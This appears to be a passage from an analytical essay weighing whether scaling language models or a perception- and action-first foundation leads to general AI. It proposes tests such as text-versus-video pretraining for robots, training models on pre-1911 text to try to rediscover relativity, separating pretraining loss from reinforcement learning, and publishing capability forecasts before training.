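Poor hardware is the easiest explanation to check, because most robot recordings come from people steering the robot. If an operator can fold a towel with a pair of grippers, a model that fails with the same grippers has some other problem. Better hands and a sense of touch might still matter for tasks that operators find difficult. But hardware can't explain why models misjudge whether a vehicle fits between two parked cars, since answering that question requires no robot.

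Scarce data explains more of the weakness in movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that Google's RT-1 learned from 130,000 recorded attempts, π0 from about 10,000 hours of robot data, and LingBot-VLA from about 20,000 hours. It also reports that LingBot-VLA kept improving as its data grew from 3,000 hours to 20,000. These amounts are tiny compared with the supply of text. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 500 million hours to read a training set of 10 trillion tokens, which is 25,000 times the length of LingBot-VLA's recordings. Figure's result also supports this explanation.

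Lack of investment is mostly the same explanation as lack of data, because data is what robot companies need to buy. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. Text needed no such spending, because people had already written it for their own reasons.

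People who think the foundation is missing can accept all of this, because they have always said that text leaves out perception and action, and the data that helped Figure's robots most were recordings of people perceiving and acting. The broad scaling thesis also allows developers to add such data, so the two views disagree here about whether it can be added after language training. So far this order has worked, at least for tidying and folding, and no system that learned perception and action before language has produced a comparable result.

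Comparing robots with children gives a better argument for a missing foundation. LingBot-VLA and V-JEPA 2 have each learned from more hours of recordings than a four-year-old has been awake. The recordings lack touch and balance, so hour for hour they are poorer than a child's experience. But a four-year-old can pick up an unfamiliar toy in an unfamiliar house almost every time. Scarce data can explain why robots lag behind chatbots, but not why children need so little data.

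## Tests that would separate the two views

Better robots can support either view, since robot controllers have benefited both from starting as language models and from recordings of people doing chores. To choose between the views, researchers need results that the two sides predicted differently in advance.

### Why ordinary progress settles so little

A result changes the odds between two views only as far as they gave it different probabilities:

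new odds = old odds × P(result | view A) / P(result | view B)

Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and robots have a 90% chance of improving this year under the first view and an 80% chance under the second. If robots do improve, the probability of the first view rises only from 50% to 53%. If the chances had been 70% and 20%, it would have risen to 78%.

A leading model's test result is usually about as likely under one view as under the other, because these models are trained with images and rewards as well as text. Critics can attribute a success to those additions, and supporters can attribute a failure to insufficient scale.

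OpenAI's loss curve can fit two different accounts. Raschka took it as confirmation that pretraining had never plateaued and had only become "boring" while reinforcement learning got the attention. Mowshowitz took its flat stretch as a sign that most of the company's progress before 2026 came from post-training.

Yudkowsky's complaint about missing forecasts matters because anyone can draw up a list of abilities and losses afterwards that fits whatever happened. The complaint also applies to critics, though Bender and Koller are among the few who named a task in advance, in their octopus argument.

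### Six tests

Lupyan et al. predicted the result of the test without language, and Zahavy predicted the result of the rediscovery test. The other predictions in the table follow from each side's arguments.

| Test | Broad scaling thesis predicts | Wrong-foundation view predicts | Nearest version so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train equal networks on text, on video and on both | Text does best on abstract tasks, and both together do best overall | Video does best on physical tasks, and text adds little to it there | Text models and video models exist, but differ in size, data and method |
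| Train a large network without language | It matches animals but struggles with analogies and other people's beliefs | It can learn these too, at least if it can also act | V-JEPA 2 learned from video, but Meta tested it on other tasks |
| Ask a model trained on old text for a later discovery | Larger models come closer | Models recombine old ideas at any size | Several small models, mostly failures |
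| Train robots with and without language pretraining | A text start greatly reduces the robot data needed | A start from video or action reduces it more | Run with models that had learned from text and images together |
| Vary loss and post-training separately | Lower loss raises what post-training can achieve | Enough experience makes the starting point unimportant | Small experiments and comparisons of released models |
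| Publish predicted abilities before training | Abilities appear near the predicted loss | Written abilities do, but physical ones lag | One vague forecast by loss and a clearer one by year |

### Text, video and both

In the most direct comparison, researchers would train three networks of the same size with the same computing power, one on text, one on video, and one on both. They would then give all three the same small amount of practice on new tasks.

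The choice of tasks could decide the result. A written exam favours the text network, and judging depth in photographs favours the video network. Tenenbaum's tables of red and yellow blocks would be fairer, because researchers can describe or film them and ask both networks which blocks will fall.

Networks trained with equal computing power may also get different amounts of information, since most of each second of video repeats the one before. The training method matters too, so researchers would have to try more than one on each kind of data. If the video network learned by predicting pixels and lost, LeCun could blame that method. If it learned by JEPA and won, supporters of text could credit JEPA rather than the video.

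Sutton would expect all three networks to fall short, because none of them acts. To test his version of the wrong-foundation view, researchers would need a fourth network that used the same amount of computing power to act in a simulated world and learn from the results.

The video network, if large enough, could also serve as the language-free system that Lupyan et al. have in mind. They expect such a system to have difficulty with analogies, with other people's beliefs, and with learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

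A film without words can test whether a network tracks people's beliefs. In the film, someone puts a ball in a box and leaves the room. Someone else moves the ball to a basket, and the first person comes back. A network that tracks beliefs should predict that the first person will look in the box, while one that tracks only the ball will predict the basket.

Keeping language out of the training data is harder. Internet video is full of speech, subtitles and street signs, so researchers would have to remove the sound and blur the writing. Even then, the videos would show behavior shaped by language, such as someone following a recipe. Lupyan et al. cite a finding that adding language to networks trained on images brings the networks' representations much closer to people's. This makes the paper's prediction more plausible, but it doesn't show that the networks reason better.

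If the language-free network succeeded, that would be stronger evidence against Lupyan et al. than against the broad scaling thesis. Lupyan et al. argue that language may hold the key to more general AI. The broad thesis requires only that starting from text works, so it could still be true if starting from video also worked.

### The robot test with two more starting points

The experiments that compared pretrained robot controllers with randomly initialized ones used networks pretrained on pictures and text together. Adding controllers pretrained only on text and others pretrained only on video would show how much each kind of data contributes.

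Researchers would then train each network on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 robot demonstrations and estimate how many it needs to reach, say, 60% success. If the network pretrained on text needs 2,000 and the randomly initialized one needs 10,000, pretraining on text has cut the robot data needed by four fifths. If the network pretrained on video needs only 500, text still helps, but video helps more.

A text-only network cannot take in images, so it needs an added image network. Training that network could introduce language or give one group better image processing. Using the same image network for every group, trained on video without words, would avoid this. Pretraining might also help for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning, such as leaving the weights in a range that makes further training easier. A control group pretrained on text with the words shuffled would show how much of the benefit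 comes from such effects.

### Models that have read only old text

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes rediscovery more generally as a test of whether AI can do transformative science.

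Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, predicts that a language model will fail to come up with the starting assumptions of Einstein's theory. He divides discovery into three kinds of inference. Induction finds a rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents a new rule to explain something odd. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, which leaves abduction. Zahavy thinks a language model cannot make this "jump", though he accepts that a modern one could plausibly do the deductions if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

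Researchers could already run such a test on several models. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a 340-million-parameter model on pre-1900 text for about $80. *GPT-1905* has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text that includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but stops just before special relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 text, the largest such model its makers know of.

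Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tested the physics directly with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on text from before 1900. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily summarized *Nature*'s account of the attempt in September 2026. Hla's prompts described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment with an elevator. One of the model's answers was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, producing plausible period prose with little sign that it understood the physics.

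The one good answer is hard to score. Newton had already argued that light consists of particles, so a model could get something like this from old books on optics. Someone who knows the right answer and reads enough output will also find a sentence that resembles it. A fairer procedure would mix these answers with the model's answers to puzzles whose obvious solutions turned out to be wrong, and have judges rate them without knowing which were which.

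We can't learn much from the failures either. The elevator thought experiment leads towards one of Einstein's central assumptions, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, so Hla had already given the model part of the jump. If it still couldn't get any further, it was probably too weak to make the deductions as well, and Zahavy's argument is about models that can make them.

#### Old text is scarce, badly scanned and contaminated

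By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training talkie took

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations

That is about a thirtieth of what Chinchilla used in 2022. Levine and his colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion. A supporter of scaling could therefore blame any failure on a shortage of data, which money can't fix because nobody can write more text from before 1931.

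Transcription errors make scanned texts less useful for training. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple clean-up raised the figure to 70%. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Later knowledge still gets into models meant to be trained only on older text. talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because of misdated documents and later introductions to old books. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, mentions that the maker of another model, meant to use only text from before 1424, found eighteenth-century editorial text in 19% of its documents. A single misdated physics textbook could invalidate the test that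 Hassabis proposed.

Researchers can look for later text that leaked into a model's training data by checking whether the model assigns lower probability to later events than to earlier ones. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a model can pass this check and still have seen later text, so it also questioned models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. This second test finds leaks about the listed events but could miss a stray page about curved space.

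Training a model built on old text to answer questions can also introduce modern ideas. Levine's team used Claude to judge talkie's answers during post-training, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in modern-style lists after post-training.

#### Easier questions for old models

Rediscovering relativity is a poor first test because nearly every model will score zero. Levine and colleagues chose an easier test, using models trained on old text that contained nothing about digital computers. They gave these models a few example Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 tries at each problem. For comparison, they trained models of the same design, using the same computing power, on modern text from the web.

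The old-text models did far worse than their twins, but improved slowly and steadily with size. Every correct solution was a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the function that shifts the letters back by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some grasp of inverse functions, but it may also have been a lucky edit, since the model had 100 tries.

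This design separates the views better than a single famous discovery because it measures how performance changes with model size. The broad thesis predicts that larger models trained on old text will write longer programs that resemble none of the examples. If the models only recombine existing material, they should improve only at small edits. Comparing talkie with its twin also shows how much of its weakness comes from missing knowledge. When the team removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered, talkie's deficit on general knowledge tests shrank by about half. The two models were about equal on language and arithmetic.

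Later cutoffs would give models more and cleaner text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on old Polish, lists several model families of this kind, including ChronoGPT, which has a model for every year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could ask each model for results from the years after its cutoff.

#### Disguising a discovery

A cheaper approach is to take an ordinary modern model and disguise the discovery it is asked to make. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark results as puzzles without the field's usual vocabulary. It is hard to know whether the model still recognizes the results.

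*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with an open model of 20 billion parameters. The model was given pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the problem. It chose correctly 87% of the time when the names were visible and 48% when they were disguised, where guessing would give 50%. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time even in disguise, presumably because it recognized the formula.

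This model's answers therefore came from the history of science in its training text, not from an evaluation of the explanations. The test covered only one fairly small model and five cases, two of them invented. The result is still a good reason to distrust any claim of rediscovery by a model trained on the textbooks.

Testing models on unsolved problems avoids both leaked answers and known problems in disguise, since no text contains the solutions. The matrix multiplication result was a success on this kind of test, but a success by a text-only model would separate the two views better.

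### Changing loss and post-training separately

To separate what prediction contributes from what experience contributes, a developer could save copies of one model at several points during pretraining, each with a lower loss than the last. Every copy would then get several different amounts of the same reinforcement learning. The scores could be fitted with

score = a + b × P + c × R + d × P × R

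where P is the amount of pretraining, R is the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other letters are constants to be estimated. If Pachocki is right that later training harnesses what prediction produced, c should be near zero and d large, so rewards would do little for a poorly pretrained model and a lot for a good one. If Silver is right, c should be large, and a model with no pretraining at all should get far on rewards alone.

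For example, if a given amount of reinforcement learning adds 5 points to a model with a pretraining loss of 0.91 and 20 points to one with a loss of 0.80, then most of its benefit depends on pretraining. A gain of 15 points for both models would mean that the benefit doesn't depend mostly on pretraining.

The two can vary fairly independently. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's loss. The main confound is that developers tune reinforcement learning to the particular model they are training. A recipe tuned on the best copy would understate how well the others can perform, so each copy should be tuned separately, with the same budget.

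Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue ran a similar test with small models and artificial problems, and found that practice worked best when pretraining had already supplied the component skills. For larger models, there are only comparisons between finished models. In addition to Ivanov's comparison, Epoch AI estimates that its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Things other than reasoning training would then account for about 43% of the pace. But models without reasoning also get post-training, and developers may have put less effort into them.

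An unplanned version of this test could come from regulation. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to propose loss as a shared measure for safety standards. If developers agreed not to push loss below a set level, pretraining would stop advancing while post-training continued. Ivanov estimates that such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, if his results for open models apply elsewhere. He also points out that developers could cheat by inflating a model's loss. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be as capable as any other, but its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

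### Writing predictions down first

The last test requires almost no extra computing power, because companies are training the models anyway. Before a training run, the developer would publish the loss it expects. Both sides would then name tasks, scores and dates, and an independent evaluator would test the finished model.

OpenAI's forecasts are only partly testable. According to overfeed.news, it expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but this is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify which capabilities. OpenAI gave dates in *AI progress and recommendations*, where it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. That forecast was useful because people could check it. By November 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, so the forecast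 was too cautious by more than a year.

A good prediction would be that the first public model with a loss of 0.70 will answer at least 80% of the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. A critic who thinks text is the wrong foundation might predict less than 65%. Developers could train for the chosen test, so whoever runs it should keep the questions secret or write new ones after the model is trained. Insiders may also know the results of smaller training runs, which would make their accurate forecasts weaker evidence for their theory.

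It would take a series of correct predictions, not just one, to show that loss can be used to forecast abilities, as advocates of scaling have so far assumed.

### Which test to run first

For its cost, the robot test with text-only and video-only starts would tell us most. It is about the point on which the two views contradict each other, and nobody has to judge whether a sentence resembles Einstein. Training three networks with 3 billion parameters, each with the computing power needed for a trillion tokens of text, would take

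3 × 6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^22 operations

That is less than a tenth of what Chinchilla used, and about a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The same three networks could also be used to compare text with video and to run a small version of the test without language. Results at this size might not hold for much larger networks, so it would be worth training a few smaller sets of networks too, to see whether the differences grow or shrink with size.

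The worst result for supporters of scaling would be that, at every model size, pretraining on text saved no more robot data than pretraining on shuffled words. They would also have trouble explaining the results if models trained only on old text stopped improving at Python while otherwise identical models trained on modern text kept improving, or if a series of published predictions failed.

The strongest evidence against the wrong-foundation view would be that models trained first on text need fewer demonstrations than models trained first on video. Zahavy's claim is easier to refute than most because he says language models are structurally unable to make the jump. A single model with a clean 1911 training cutoff would refute it if, without being told about elevators, the model proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.
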